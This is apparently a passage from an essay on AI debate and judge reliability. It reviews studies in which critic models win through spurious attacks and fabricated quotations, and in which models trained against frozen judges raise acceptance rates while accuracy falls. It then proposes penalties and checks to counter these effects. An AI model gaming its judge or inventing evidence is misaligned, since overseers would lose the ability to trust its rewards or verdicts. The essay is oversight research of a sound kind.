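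An organiser should decide whether to use the proposer's answers or the judge's verdicts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want only the answers of the proposer, Alice. They compare the critic, Bob, to a defence attorney who argues the case as strongly as he can, and they discard his critiques after training. This is reasonable if Alice's answers improve, but a villager deciding whether to drink from a well needs a verdict that an aggressive critic cannot overturn.

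Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training. When most solutions are correct, a critic can seldom win by finding a real mistake, which may be one reason spurious attacks took over. Another reason may be the stricter word limit in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

The choice of judge matters too. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained small models against frozen judges, without a critic, in twelve pairings. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Even one of the better judges accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

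Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less after it. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that hacking is worst when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises, but Wang found no clear evidence that this gap explained the difference. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. Judges of about the same size from different families also differed widely, so an organiser should test a judge on the task instead of going by its size.

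### Classical rules worth testing

Wells and colleagues suggest two remedies they have not yet tested. Both debaters could write their final statements at the same time, and a critic could receive a large penalty if the proposer shows that the criticism is spurious. The penalty resembles the Nyāya rule against false charges.

Suppose a critic has a 30% chance of getting a correct solution rejected, and earns one point if it succeeds. Attacking earns 0.3 points on average and conceding earns nothing, so the critic will attack. If an expert checks one debate in ten and penalizes the critic for false charges, the penalty must exceed three points to make conceding the better choice. A penalty this large might also deter a critic who is fairly sure of a real fault. The Nyāya rules dealt with this by punishing missed faults as well.

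None of the experiments described here tried this pair of penalties, or the other rules in the table.

| Rule | A way to test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Punish false charges and missed faults (Nyāya) | Check a random tenth of debates against an answer key and fine the critic for either | The judge rejects fewer correct answers without accepting more wrong ones |
| Restate the opponent's point before attacking it (Nyāya) | Make the critic quote the step it attacks, and have a program check the quotation | The critic invents less and the verdicts improve |
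| Reply to every objection (scholastic) | Make some judges answer each objection in writing, while others write as much in any form they like | The first group is right more often, or readers find its mistakes more easily |
| Record the losing view (rabbinic) | Give a second panel either the verdict alone or the verdict with the minority's reasons | Panels that see the reasons correct more wrong verdicts without overturning more right ones |

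The quotation rule would be the easiest to try. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, Bob routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution, which a text search would have exposed. A search would not catch a critic who quoted a correct step accurately and then called it wrong.

Requiring a written reply to each objection might help a judge who has stopped looking closely, as the judge whose explanations shrank to 500 words seems to have done. Liu and colleagues give another reason to try it. Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The first group may have been better judges to begin with, so only an experiment that told some people what to attend to could show whether the advice works. If somebody later trained a frozen AI judge, it might learn to satisfy the rule with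 empty replies, so the test should include readers who look for mistakes.

### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments used mathematics, programming, reading comprehension, science or detective stories, because researchers can check the verdicts against known answers. Without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues would have seen Alice's rewards rise and might have concluded that she was improving. Philosophical disputes have no answer key, and Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones in such subjects.

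Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful AI judge. This would show whether the weaker judge agrees with the stronger one. But AI judges often make the same mistakes, and in a dispute about free will nobody could easily show that both were wrong.

Some tests of a judge can be run without knowing the right answer. Liu and colleagues measured how often people chose a side when that side used tricks and when its opponent did, and the calculation does not depend on who committed the crime. Researchers could do the same with a debate about free will. If adding jargon to one side's speeches changes the verdict, the judge is responding to something irrelevant to the question. A judge who passes could still be wrong, but one who fails should not decide which debaters earn a reward.
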